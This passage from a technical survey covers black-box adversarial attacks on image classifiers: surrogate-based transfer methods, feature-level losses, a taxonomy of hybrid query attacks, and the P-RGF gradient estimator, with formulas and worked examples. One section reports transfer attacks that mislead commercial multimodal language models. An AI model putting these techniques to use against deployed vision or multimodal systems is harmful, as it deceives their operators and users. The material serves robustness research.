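Computing this exactly would require second derivatives, so the attack, AFA, approximates it using differences between gradients at four nearby points. In early tests, the combined direction began to point against the loss gradient after about seven steps. To fix this, AFA adds the gradients at the extra points directly to the update. With the paper's settings, λ is only about 0.003, so the gradient differences contribute little and the update is close to a plain sum of the four gradients. Much of AFA's benefit may therefore come from averaging over more neighbours. AFA computes 80 gradients per step.

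With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AFA beat all six baselines on every other network tested. It fooled the related Inception-v4 on 95.2% of images, compared with 90.5% for PGN, and a vision transformer on 56.7%, compared with 50.7%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its lead on the same transformer shrank to one percentage point, 48.7% compared with 47.7%.

The ranking of flatness methods is unsettled. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF was the best gradient method at 77.5%, and PGN came second at 70.6%. MEF chooses its neighbours by neighbourhood conditional sampling, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, PGN usually beat an attack that used the same technique.

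### Changing the surrogates from step to step

Each model added to an ensemble needs another gradient at every step. Attackers have therefore usually kept to fewer than five surrogates, although many more are free to download. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, observed that the attack need not use the same models throughout. Their Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) repeats four operations:

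1. Pick m models at random from a pool of s.
2. Average their logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the averaged logits.
4. Take a momentum step.

The compute per step depends only on m, the number of models sampled at each step. With m = 4, a pool of s = 20 models and ten steps, an attack uses about 18 different models on average, while each step takes only the compute of four. A quirk of one model affects only the steps that include it.

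Yang and colleagues combined SEA with eight transfer methods and tested the resulting adversarial images on eight unseen models, four of them defended. On average, the images succeeded 82.4% of the time with a fixed ensemble of four surrogates and 90.9% with SEA, which used four of 20 surrogates. The gain was largest for plain momentum, from 72.6% to 88.4%, and smallest for PGN, from 92.9% to 95.9%. Attacks that already average over many neighbouring images apparently gain less from averaging over models.

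Using all 20 models at every step worked better than random selection, reaching 95.2%, but took five times as much computation. Adding models helped less once the pool held about 20. SEA also outperformed the fixed ensemble on commercial multimodal models. In tests on 100 images per model, it changed Qwen's label for 52 images and ChatGLM's for 50, compared with 40 and 39 for the fixed ensemble.

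An ensemble attack can also overfit to one member of the ensemble. In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) averaged the losses of four vision transformers and found that the model with the largest loss dominated the gradient. The attack fooled that model almost every time, but fooled two of the others on less than 80% of images. Cao and colleagues gave more weight to models with smaller losses. They also randomly changed each surrogate, for instance by switching off some of its attention heads, and tuned the amount of randomness by testing transfer to the other surrogates. With both changes and a larger step size, their attack beat the best earlier ensemble method by 15.3 percentage points on average against convolutional networks.

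### Why internal layers may be more alike than outputs

All the methods so far raise a loss on the surrogate's final output. A feature prior uses an internal layer instead. Two networks trained for different tasks may share no labels, yet both need to detect edges, textures and parts of objects. Each network's last layer then combines these features to suit its own list of labels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, used this reasoning to attack classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft using only knowledge of ImageNet models. They argued that a loss on the last layer would overfit to ImageNet, so they disrupted a middle layer instead. Their attack beat earlier ones by up to 25.91 percentage points on average on these specialised tasks. For a photograph of a car, the averaged feature maps of an ImageNet network highlighted nearly the same areas as the features of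 a network trained on cars.

That picture is a single example, and the same work found feature maps that responded strongly to the wrong parts of an image. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) cites broader evidence that larger disturbances in a middle layer generally come with better transfer. Neither result shows that models share every internal feature, so the attacker has to choose which features to change.

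### Three feature-level losses

Let z(x) be the list of numbers that one chosen layer of the surrogate produces for the image x. Each method below defines a loss on z, and the attack then takes the usual gradient steps within the usual budget.

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) improves an adversarial image that another attack has already made. Call that image x₁. The difference z(x₁) − z(x) serves as a guide direction in feature space, and the projection version of ILA looks for an image x′ that moves as far as possible along it:

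maximise (z(x′) − z(x)) · (z(x₁) − z(x))

A second version scores the length and the direction of the change separately. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) reports that both depend on the layer, and that an attacker can pick a nearly optimal layer without testing any other model.

ILA's weakness is that it relies on a direction fixed in advance. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that the final perturbation inevitably drifts away from this direction, so the result may be worse than it could be. The paper's method, ILPD, looks for a good direction and a large change in a single stage.

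The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) replaces the guide with a weight for each feature. The obvious weight is the gradient of the correct label's logit with respect to that feature. According to *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021), this raw gradient is noisy and often large outside the object, probably because of quirks of the model. FIA therefore blanks out random pixels, computes the gradient, repeats this with new random masks, and adds up the results:

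w = (1/C)·Σₖ ∂ℓ(x ⊙ Mₖ)/∂z

Here ℓ is the correct label's logit, Mₖ is a mask of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and C scales w to unit length. Features that belong to the object should matter under most masks, while accidental ones should vary and cancel. The attack then solves

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ·zᵢ(x′)

which lowers the features that support the correct label and raises those that count against it.

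The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) uses a series of images that lead from a baseline x₀, such as a black picture, to the original. It averages the gradient of the correct label's output over this path to get a weight aᵢ for each feature. The attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ(x′) = aᵢ·(zᵢ(x′) − zᵢ(x₀))

and the attack minimises the positive attributions minus γ times the sizes of the negative ones. The path helps when the classifier is already very sure of its answer, since an important feature can then have a gradient near zero at the original image. If γ = 1 and the attributions enter without further scaling, the loss is simply Σᵢ Aᵢ(x′). The baseline then adds only a constant, and NAA differs from FIA only in how it averages the gradients that make up the weights.

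### A worked example of feature weighting

Take a layer with three features and an image of a dog for which z(x) = (4, 3, 2). Feature 1 responds to the dog's ears, feature 2 to a background pattern that only this surrogate uses, and feature 3 to something that counts against "dog". The raw gradient of the "dog" logit is (0.4, 0.9, −0.3). Three masked copies give these gradients:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
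|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Mask 2 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Mask 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0 | −0.9 |

Dividing the sum by its length, 1.5, gives FIA's weights, w = (0.8, 0, −0.6). The loss at the original image is therefore 0.8·4 + 0·3 − 0.6·2 = 2.0.

Perturbation P removes the background pattern and gives z = (4, 0, 2). Perturbation Q weakens the ears and strengthens feature 3, which gives z = (2, 3, 4).

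With the raw gradient as weights, the loss starts at 3.7. P lowers it to 1.0 and Q only to 2.3, so the attack selects P, which would have no effect on a target model that doesn't use the pattern. With FIA's weights, the loss is 2.0 after P and −0.8 after Q, so the attack selects Q. The masks therefore shift the attack toward features that another network is more likely to use.

ILA has no such filter. If the first attack changed the features by (−1, −2, 0), the projection score is 6 for P and 2 for Q, so ILA strengthens the original mistake.

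### How feature methods compare with gradient methods

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the three original feature losses, ILA, FIA and NAA, each averaged roughly 40% over the 13 models, about the same as MI-FGSM alone. BFA's better weights raised the average to about 71%, level with SIA but below the best gradient and transformation methods. BFA computes its weights from images along the attack's path and treats positive and negative weights differently.

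Wang and colleagues warn against comparing categories directly, because an attacker can combine them, for example by computing FIA's loss on SIA's transformed copies. The low scores of the early feature losses therefore show only that a feature loss with poor weights is no better than an ordinary loss, not that features are useless.

Zheng and colleagues found similar results in BlackboxBench, which covers methods up to 2023. SIA was the strongest untargeted transfer attack, while FIA, NAA and two methods that modify the surrogate generally needed larger perturbation budgets to stay effective. A plausible reason is that suppressing the features of a whole object takes a larger change than pushing an image across the nearest decision boundary. An attacker with a small perturbation budget should probably prefer gradient-side methods.

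The evidence for targeted attacks is mixed. One approach computes FIA-style weights for both the original and the target label, then fine-tunes a finished image toward the target's features and away from the original's. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) builds on this by using all the images that fine-tuning produces. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing internal features consistently beats changing output scores, but their averages don't fully support this, since feature fine-tuning reached 13.3%, compared with 14.8% for an attack that simply raises the target label's logit.

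A method that mixes features of unaltered images into the surrogate's layers during the attack did much better, at 37.7%, but it works more like an input transformation applied inside the network. L2T, which learns what image transformations to combine at each step, had the best result, at 56.6%.

### Image encoders as surrogates for multimodal models

A multimodal language model takes images and text and answers in text. It has no fixed list of labels for a surrogate classifier to reproduce, so attackers compare features instead. The usual surrogates are CLIP encoders, which give a matching image and caption similar feature vectors. The attacker alters a source image until the encoders give it features similar to those of a chosen target image, hoping that the multimodal model will describe the target.

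Most such attacks compare only the encoder's final output. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) compared how different layers arrange the same 1,000 pictures and captions. Pictures and text matched well several layers before the end, and some of these layers resembled the multimodal models' own image encoders more closely than the final layer did. Early layers were a poor choice because pictures and text don't yet correspond there. The best layer depends on the target, with middle layers working for classifiers with unfamiliar labels and late layers for models that connect images with language.

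In September 2026 Nie and colleagues compared their attack, which uses several late layers, with six earlier methods. Each method altered 1,000 photographs within an l∞ budget of 16/255, without querying the models under attack. A commercial model then described the altered image and the target image, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5, which is a looser test than requiring the model to return one exact label.

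| Attack | Surrogates | Average success on six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 6 | 69.7% |
| Nie and colleagues | 3 | 81.4% |

The six models included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and success on individual models ranged from 77.2% to 85.7%. M-Attack and FOA-Attack used the same three CLIP encoders as the new method, so better surrogates cannot explain the gain over them. Nie and colleagues count six surrogates for MPCAttack in one place but list five in another. In an ablation test, adding the late image layers and changing nothing else raised average success from 60.7% to 71.2%.

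Nie and colleagues also tested the altered images on a different task, asking the six models questions about them. Accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered images to 16.1% on altered ones. Smaller budgets weakened the attack considerably. Average success in the description test was 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. More reasoning by the model did not reliably protect against the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

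## A classification of the ways surrogate knowledge enters an attack

The transfer attacks described so far use surrogates to build the whole image. Attackers who also query the target can use a surrogate in other ways, but the usual labels don't distinguish between them. "Score-based", for example, describes only what the target returns, so it covers both P-RGF, which uses a surrogate's gradient to choose its queries, and Square Attack, which uses no surrogate.

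*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "hybrid" for attacks that use both surrogates and queries. It divides most hybrids into attacks where the surrogate makes querying more efficient and attacks where the target's answers improve the surrogate. This is a good start, but the first type covers several very different ways of making querying more efficient.

### Where the surrogate acts

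Sorting attacks by the step in which the surrogate acts gives seven classes.

- Whole perturbation: the attacker computes the finished image on surrogates and submits it.
- Starting point: the attacker builds an image on a surrogate and begins the query-based search from there. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, started from images that had failed to transfer.
- Sampled directions: the attacker still probes at random but favours directions suggested by the surrogate's gradient. Brunner and colleagues did this in a label-only attack, according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks*.
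- Set of directions or subspace: the attacker probes only along directions taken from surrogates, or combinations of them. Subspace Attack and ODS-RGF both work this way.
- Predicted loss: the attacker uses the surrogate's loss at a candidate image to predict the target's loss, and queries only promising candidates. A Bayesian optimiser, which models the loss from the queries made so far, can use the surrogate's loss as its initial guess.
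- Learned generator: the attacker uses surrogates to train a network that produces perturbations, then searches with it by querying the target. CG-Attack and DifAttack, both described by Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, are examples.
- Parameters or ensemble weights: the attacker uses the target's answers to retrain the surrogate or to change how much each member of an ensemble counts. BASES, the ensemble search that fooled Google Cloud Vision in a few queries, changes the weights.

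In the last class, the attacker uses information from the target to improve the surrogate. This doesn't alter an image by itself, so the attacker must also use the surrogate in one of the other six ways.

The damage a poor surrogate does depends on the class of attack. If the surrogate supplies the whole perturbation, the attack fails. If it supplies only the starting point, the attacker can still search from there, perhaps using more queries. If it biases the sampling, the attacker wastes some queries but can still reach every direction, provided the bias is not total. If it confines the search to a subspace, the attacker cannot recover the part of the target's gradient outside that subspace, however many queries they make.

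Attacks also differ in whether the surrogate's knowledge comes from its output or its internal features, what feedback the attacker uses, and whether the surrogate stays frozen or changes during the attack. The table classifies fifteen attacks, including SimBA++ and its extension LeBA, both from *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020).

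| Attack | Where the surrogate acts | Knowledge used | Feedback used | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble attack of Liu and colleagues | Whole perturbation | Output gradient | None | Frozen |
| MI-FGSM | Whole perturbation | Output gradient | None | Frozen |
| FIA | Whole perturbation | Features | None | Frozen |
| Hybrid Batch Attacks | Starting point; parameters | Output gradient | Scores | Updated |
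| SimBA++ | Starting point; sampled directions | Output gradient | Scores | Frozen |
| P-RGF | Sampled directions | Output gradient | Scores | Frozen |
| Brunner and colleagues' attack | Sampled directions | Output gradient | Label | Frozen |
| Subspace Attack | Set of directions | Output gradient | Scores | Frozen |
| ODS-RGF | Set of directions | Output gradient | Scores | Frozen |
| Bayesian optimisation with a surrogate prior | Predicted loss | Output loss | Scores | Frozen |
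| CG-Attack | Learned generator | Output | Scores | Frozen |
| DifAttack | Learned generator | Output | Scores | Frozen |
| Substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues | Parameters; whole perturbation | Output gradient | Label | Updated |
| BASES | Ensemble weights; whole perturbation | Output gradient | Scores | Updated |
| LeBA | Starting point; sampled directions; parameters | Output gradient | Scores | Updated |

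DifAttack separates an image's "adversarial feature" from its "visual feature". These features come from an autoencoder that the attacker trains on pairs of clean and adversarial images, so they are not a feature prior taken from the surrogate's internal layers. CG-Attack freezes the surrogate, keeps some of the generator parameters learned from surrogates, and updates the rest with queries to the target.

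### Why the substitute attack is already a hybrid

Surveys usually classify the substitute attack as a transfer attack. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, describe it as one of the first black-box attacks and categorize it as transfer, though they note that the attacker has query access. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* likewise defines transfer attacks as those in which the attacker trains a surrogate to approximate the target.

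This makes sense if only the last step counts, since the attacker never corrects the finished image. But each round of training queries depends on the target's earlier answers, because the attacker uses the label the target gave an image to decide how to alter that image for the next query.

The ensemble attack has no such loop, as Liu and colleagues point out. Papernot and colleagues also warned that a large number of extra queries is easy to detect.

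Attacks should be classified separately by whether they query the target to learn about it and whether they use its responses to change the image under attack. The ensemble attack does neither, and P-RGF does both. The substitute attack learns from queries but does not use them to correct the final image, so it is transfer-based in how it makes the image and hybrid in how it uses queries.

Researchers who emphasise the queries classify it differently. Cheng and colleagues group it with attacks that use both transferability and queries. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* counts queries that align a substitute with the target as part of a query-based attack. Some definitions don't fit their own examples. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes transfer attacks as relying on training surrogates, but one of its examples is the ensemble attack, for which Liu and colleagues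 downloaded networks that were already trained.

### An attack that belongs to several classes

SimBA++ is a good test because it fits two classes equally well. It builds on SimBA, which picks a random direction, tries a small step forwards and then backwards, and keeps a step that helps. Yang and colleagues added surrogate knowledge in three stages:

1. SimBA+ picks each pixel coordinate with a probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there, and spreads the change over neighbouring pixels. The surrogate shapes the sampled directions.
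2. SimBA++ also runs a momentum-based transfer attack on the surrogate, so the surrogate supplies a starting point as well.
3. LeBA also retrains the surrogate on the target's scores, which adds the parameter class.

SimBA++ uses both transferred images and biased sampling, so the classes have to describe steps of an attack, and one attack can combine several. This division also makes the experiments easier to interpret, because SimBA++ differs from SimBA+ in the transfer step, and it needed fewer queries and succeeded more often.

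SimBA++ also shows that "starting point" should cover more than the first image. It alternates between transfer steps and queries, partly to escape local minima, so the surrogate supplies new starting points throughout the attack. An attack can also change class. LeBA with updating switched off is the same algorithm as SimBA++, and P-RGF can change class from step to step. When P-RGF estimates that the surrogate's gradient is accurate enough, it skips the random probes and follows that gradient directly.

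The table classifies attacks by the steps they contain, whether or not those steps help. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested three uses of a surrogate: better starting points, local models tuned with the target's outputs, and guidance for the gradient search. Only the starting points proved generally useful. The paper rejected gradient guidance because local and target gradients were nearly perpendicular on the datasets it examined. But P-RGF, published the same year, saved queries with this kind of guidance, so the negative result in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* does not rule out the whole class.

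### The threat-model survey

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by the attacker's resources instead of the surrogate's role. Their scheme has four axes:

- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image;
- whether the target returns a label, scores for the top k labels, or scores for every label;
- whether the attacker's data overlap with the target's training distribution completely, partly or not at all;
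- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

The feedback axis applies only when the attacker can query, so the table has four columns, one for no query access and three for the kinds of feedback. With six combinations of data quality and quantity, the table has 24 cells, and 12 are empty. Eight of the empty cells describe attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice. People can collect many similar images from the internet, but they can rarely sample from a company's private training distribution.

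The column for top-k scores contains only one attack, a version of NES, even though many commercial services return scores for only some labels. To test whether existing methods could easily fill such gaps, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top label and its score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the NES one but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. Extra information therefore helps only if the attack can use it. Because the experiment tested one adaptation in one column, it is weak evidence of how hard the other cells would be to fill.

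The classification is most useful for judging whether a comparison between attacks is fair. ODS-RGF had been reported to outperform Square Attack, but Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack did better once it could use the same surrogates.

The taxonomy by Suya and colleagues is much less useful for understanding how surrogates help. It classifies an attacker with a pretrained surrogate by the data used to train that surrogate, and treats the attacker as having no data of its own. As a result, Hybrid Batch Attacks, P-RGF, Subspace Attack, CG-Attack and BASES share one cell, although each uses its surrogate differently. Labels within the cell separate some of these attacks, and so does the division of hybrid attacks into two types, but Hybrid Batch Attacks and LeBA belong to both.

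The substitute attack appears under label-only access with queries because of how it uses the target. It is not listed among the hybrids, possibly because the second hybrid type covers attacks that improve an available surrogate, while Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogate from scratch.

### Other published schemes

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues put five surrogate-assisted attacks in a separate category: P-RGF, Subspace Attack, BASES, CG-Attack and its relative MCG. They call these attacks "combination-based" because each combines surrogate information with the target's responses to queries. All except Subspace Attack did better than the other score-based methods across the perturbation budgets tested, which suggests that surrogates help but that the way an attack uses them also matters.

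BlackboxBench has this category only for attacks that receive scores. It divides label-only attacks into random search and gradient estimation, so it would not separate those that use a surrogate from those that don't. Feature knowledge has its own category only among transfer attacks, which Zheng and colleagues divide by whether a method changes the input, the optimisation, the feature loss or the surrogate model.

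Mahmood and Rathbun sorted 20 attacks into transfer, score-based, decision-based (label-only) and non-traditional. The first three categories show what access an attacker needs, but they group P-RGF, which uses a surrogate, with Square Attack, which does not. Brunner and colleagues' attack fits none of the three. It uses a surrogate, which the definition of decision-based attacks excludes, but it receives no scores and, unlike a transfer attack, it corrects the final image. The non-traditional category, which includes adversarial patches and recolouring, is defined by the kind of change made to the image, so an attack could belong both to it and to one of the other three.

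Song and colleagues instead distinguish attacks by where their priors come from, separating priors learned from surrogates from generative priors that do not explicitly rely on surrogate transfer. This distinction helps define the generator class. AdvFlow, for example, searches with a pretrained generative model but needs no surrogate classifier, so it falls outside the seven classes. In tests with at most 100 queries per image, AdvFlow fooled a ResNet-50 on 18.6% of images, compared with 44.0% for CG-Attack, 46.7% for DifAttack and 82.6% for MCG. These attacks differ in more than their priors, so the gap cannot be attributed to surrogates alone.

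The surrogate and generative categories overlap, because "surrogate" describes where the knowledge comes from and "generative" describes the form in which the attacker stores it. CG-Attack, MCG and DifAttack are given as examples of surrogate priors, but they also use generative networks. *OTI* (2026) divides attacks into gradient-based, query-based and generation-based, and these categories overlap too, since CG-Attack both generates perturbations and queries the target.

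## Biasing a gradient estimate toward the surrogate's gradient

An attacker who estimates gradients from queries can improve the estimates with anything already known about the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this idea in *Prior Convictions*, with an attack that used no surrogate. They called the similarity between successive gradients a time-dependent prior and the similarity between neighbouring pixels a data-dependent prior.

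### The bandit attack

The attack treats gradient estimation as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks an action and observes only that action's loss. The action is a guess m at the gradient, and the loss falls as m aligns better with the true gradient. Under an l2 budget, the attacker starts with m = 0 and repeats four steps.

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Query the target at x + τ(m + δu) and at x + τ(m − δu), where τ and δ are small constants.
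3. Divide the difference between the two losses by τδ, multiply u by the result and a learning rate, and add this to m.
4. Move the image a fixed distance along m and project it back into the budget.

If tilting the guess toward u raises the loss more than tilting it away, step 3 moves m toward u. The attacker never resets m, so each estimate builds on all the earlier ones, and two queries per step are enough. NES instead uses many queries to estimate the gradient at one image, then starts from scratch at the next.

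The attacker adds the data-dependent prior by storing m and u at a lower resolution and enlarging them before each query, so that every pixel in a square tile gets the same value. Using tiles k pixels wide reduces the number of values to estimate by a factor of k².

The time-dependent prior alone nearly halved the failure rate of the l∞ attack on Inception-v3, from 22.2% to 11.6%. Average queries on successful attacks rose slightly, from 1,735 to 1,781, because the attack now succeeded on harder images too. On the images where NES also succeeded, the average fell to 1,214, and adding tiles lowered it to 703. Under an l2 budget, the two priors together cut failures from 34.4% to 15.5% and average queries from 2,938 to 1,858.

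### What a small alignment is worth

A surrogate's gradient can also serve as a useful prior because it is better aligned with the target's gradient than a random direction is, even though the two gradients are almost perpendicular.

The squared cosines between the target's gradient and D mutually perpendicular directions in a D-dimensional input space add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/D. At D = 150,528, a typical cosine is 0.0026. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of α = 0.05 is 87 degrees from the target's gradient, but its cosine is about 19 times that of a typical random direction.

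The number of random queries that the surrogate's gradient can replace grows with the square of its alignment α with the true gradient. Probing q random directions captures about q/D of the true gradient's squared length, where D is the number of values in the image, and the surrogate's gradient captures α². The surrogate's gradient therefore replaces about α²D random queries. That is 376 queries for α = 0.05, 135 for 0.03, and only 15 for 0.01. The number also grows with image size, so for Inception-v3, which takes images with 268,203 values, an alignment of 0.05 replaces about 670 queries.

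A negative cosine is as useful as a positive one, because a single query along the surrogate's gradient shows whether to reverse it. But the α²D estimate applies to one step at a time. A surrogate's errors probably repeat from step to step instead of cancelling like those of random estimates, so its gradient may be less useful over a whole attack than α²D suggests.

### What governs alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much a transfer attack gains from alignment. Write g for the target's gradient and v for the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε moves the image by εv. If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

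ε·(v·g) = ε·‖g‖·α

A white-box attacker would move along g and gain ε·‖g‖. The alignment α is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers. With α = 0.05, a transferred step raises the target's loss 5% as much as the best possible step.

The formula also contains ‖g‖, the size of the target's gradient, which the attacker cannot change. A target with large gradients is vulnerable even to a poorly aligned surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given image would change if it were retrained on a different sample of data. A peak in the loss that disappears after retraining is probably absent from the target's loss too.

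To test this, they trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s. They used six kinds of model, including support vector machines, neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. They usually made the simpler version with stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity during training. When alignment was higher, the perturbation made on the surrogate was more like the one a white-box attacker would make on the target, and the attack's success was closer to that of a white-box attack.

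Simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. Tests on Android malware detectors confirmed the main findings. All these models were small compared with ImageNet classifiers, so the advice to use a strongly regularised surrogate may not apply to ImageNet.

Demontis and colleagues assumed an attacker who makes no queries and so cannot measure how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. An attacker who receives scores from the target can estimate this alignment and decide at each step how much weight to give the surrogate's gradient.

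### How P-RGF chooses its directions

P-RGF, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, uses a formula for this decision. P-RGF keeps the RGF estimate ĝ and changes only how the attacker draws the q random directions uᵢ.

To find the best way, Cheng and colleagues first define the error of an estimate:

E(ĝ) = min 𝔼‖g − bĝ‖² over b ≥ 0

Here 𝔼 is the average over the random directions. The factor b allows for any rescaling of the estimate, because PGD uses only its direction. Expanding the square and inserting the best b gives

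E(ĝ) = ‖g‖² − (g·𝔼[ĝ])² / 𝔼‖ĝ‖²

When the probing step is very small, the slope along uᵢ is uᵢ·g, so each term of the estimate is (uᵢ·g)uᵢ. If every uᵢ has length 1, the error depends on the directions only through the D-by-D matrix C = 𝔼[uuᵀ]. A single term has mean Cg and mean squared length gᵀCg. Averaging q independent terms therefore gives

E(ĝ) = ‖g‖² − (gᵀCg)² / [(1 − 1/q)·gᵀC²g + (1/q)·gᵀCg]

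C describes how the attacker divides the probing among directions. Its diagonal entries always add up to 1, so probing more along one direction means probing less along others. The attacker has information about only one direction, the surrogate's gradient v, and treats all directions perpendicular to it alike:

C = λvvᵀ + (1 − λ)/(D − 1)·(I − vvᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the probing that goes to v. To draw directions with this C, the attacker takes a random direction rᵢ of length 1 perpendicular to v and sets

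uᵢ = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·rᵢ

Two values of λ reproduce existing attacks. At λ = 1, every sampled direction is v, so the attacker can skip the random probes and follow the surrogate as in a transfer attack. At λ = 1/D, C is the same in all directions and the method is plain RGF. Below 1/D, the attacker avoids the surrogate's gradient because it is less useful than a random direction.

Inserting C into the error and minimising over λ gives the optimal value, λ*:

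| Squared alignment | λ* |
|---|---|
| α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2) | 0 |
| Between the two limits | (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) |
| α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2) | 1 |

λ* rises with alignment. For any surrogate better than a random direction, it falls as q grows, because more queries make the attacker less dependent on the surrogate.

### A worked example with fifty queries

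With D = 150,528 and q = 50, the limits on α are 0.0026 and 0.0256. Below the lower limit, the surrogate's gradient is no better than a random direction. Above the upper limit, P-RGF uses only the surrogate's gradient, with no random probes, even though the angle between that gradient and the target model's may be as large as 88.5 degrees.

An alignment of 0.015 falls between the limits and gives λ* ≈ 0.0147. Each direction then has a cosine of √0.0147 ≈ 0.12 with the surrogate's gradient and is otherwise random. Trying different values of λ in the error formula shows how much this choice matters. The second column gives the estimate's effective cosine with the true gradient.

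| λ | Accuracy at α = 0.015 |
|---|---|
| 1 (surrogate only) | 0.0150 |
| 0.5 | 0.0153 |
| 0.05 | 0.0185 |
| 0.0147 (optimal) | 0.0199 |
| 1/D (plain RGF) | 0.0182 |

Splitting the probing equally, with λ = 0.5, is hardly better than using the surrogate alone. All fifty directions share the same large component along v, which dominates the average because the random parts differ and mostly cancel.

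### Measuring the alignment

To calculate λ*, the attacker needs α = v·g/‖g‖ without knowing g. One extra query gives the numerator, the slope along the surrogate's gradient:

v·g ≈ (L(x + σv) − L(x)) / σ

If the slope is negative, the attacker reverses v. For the denominator, the attacker measures the slopes along S random directions w₁ to w_S. A squared slope along a random direction averages ‖g‖²/D, so

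‖g‖ ≈ √((D/S)·Σₛ (wₛ·g)²)

Cheng and colleagues used S = 10 and measured the gradient's length only every ten steps, because it changes slowly. This adds about one query per step. The length estimated from ten random slopes is typically off by about a fifth, which is accurate enough to tell an alignment of 0.005 from one of 0.02.

### Results on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. They ran untargeted l2 attacks on 1,000 images with q = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The l2 limit allowed a root mean square change of about 3% of each colour value's range. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

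| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 1,119 (96.5%) | 710 (97.8%) | 635 (98.7%) |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 1,021 (97.8%) | 624 (99.7%) | 511 (99.3%) |
| P-RGF, λ* | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| RGF with tiles | 910 (99.1%) | 372 (100.0%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| P-RGF, λ*, with tiles | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

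Using the surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3 and 61% on ResNet-50, with almost no change in success rates. The larger reduction on ResNet-50 may reflect its close relationship to ResNet-152. Part of that reduction presumably comes from steps where λ* was 1 and the attacker skipped the fifty probes.

Fixed values of λ helped much less. With λ = 0.5, P-RGF saved only 5% to 15% of the queries and succeeded slightly less often than RGF. No fixed value can suit a whole attack, because alignment changes as the attack proceeds. On Inception-v3, the surrogate's gradient was useful at first but became less so, and the average λ* fell with it. This may be because the first steps exploit weaknesses that the surrogate and target share, leaving mainly those specific to the target. P-RGF's estimates stayed better aligned than the surrogate's gradient throughout, because the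 attacker relied more on queries as that gradient became less accurate.

The last two rows add the data-dependent prior from the bandit attack, which uses tiles to reduce the search to 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 dimensions. On VGG-16, tiles alone helped nearly as much as the surrogate, cutting the average number of queries from 749 to 372. The surrogate saved a smaller proportion of queries when the attacker already used tiles, 29% on Inception-v3 and 46% on ResNet-50.

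The surrogate contributes less when the query-based method is better. Suppose the tiled images can represent a share A² of the gradient's squared length, using d dimensions instead of D. Each random query then captures a share of about A²/d, so the surrogate's gradient is worth about α²d/A² queries. If A² were one half, an alignment of 0.05 would be worth 38 queries instead of 376.

The full bandit attack averaged 874 queries on Inception-v3 and 512 on ResNet-50, more than P-RGF on both. On VGG-16 it averaged 278 queries, fewer than the 331 for P-RGF without tiles, but it succeeded on 94.9% of images, compared with 99.6% for P-RGF. The averages leave out failed attacks, so the lower average on VGG-16 doesn't show that the bandit attack was better.

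### Targets that alter their input

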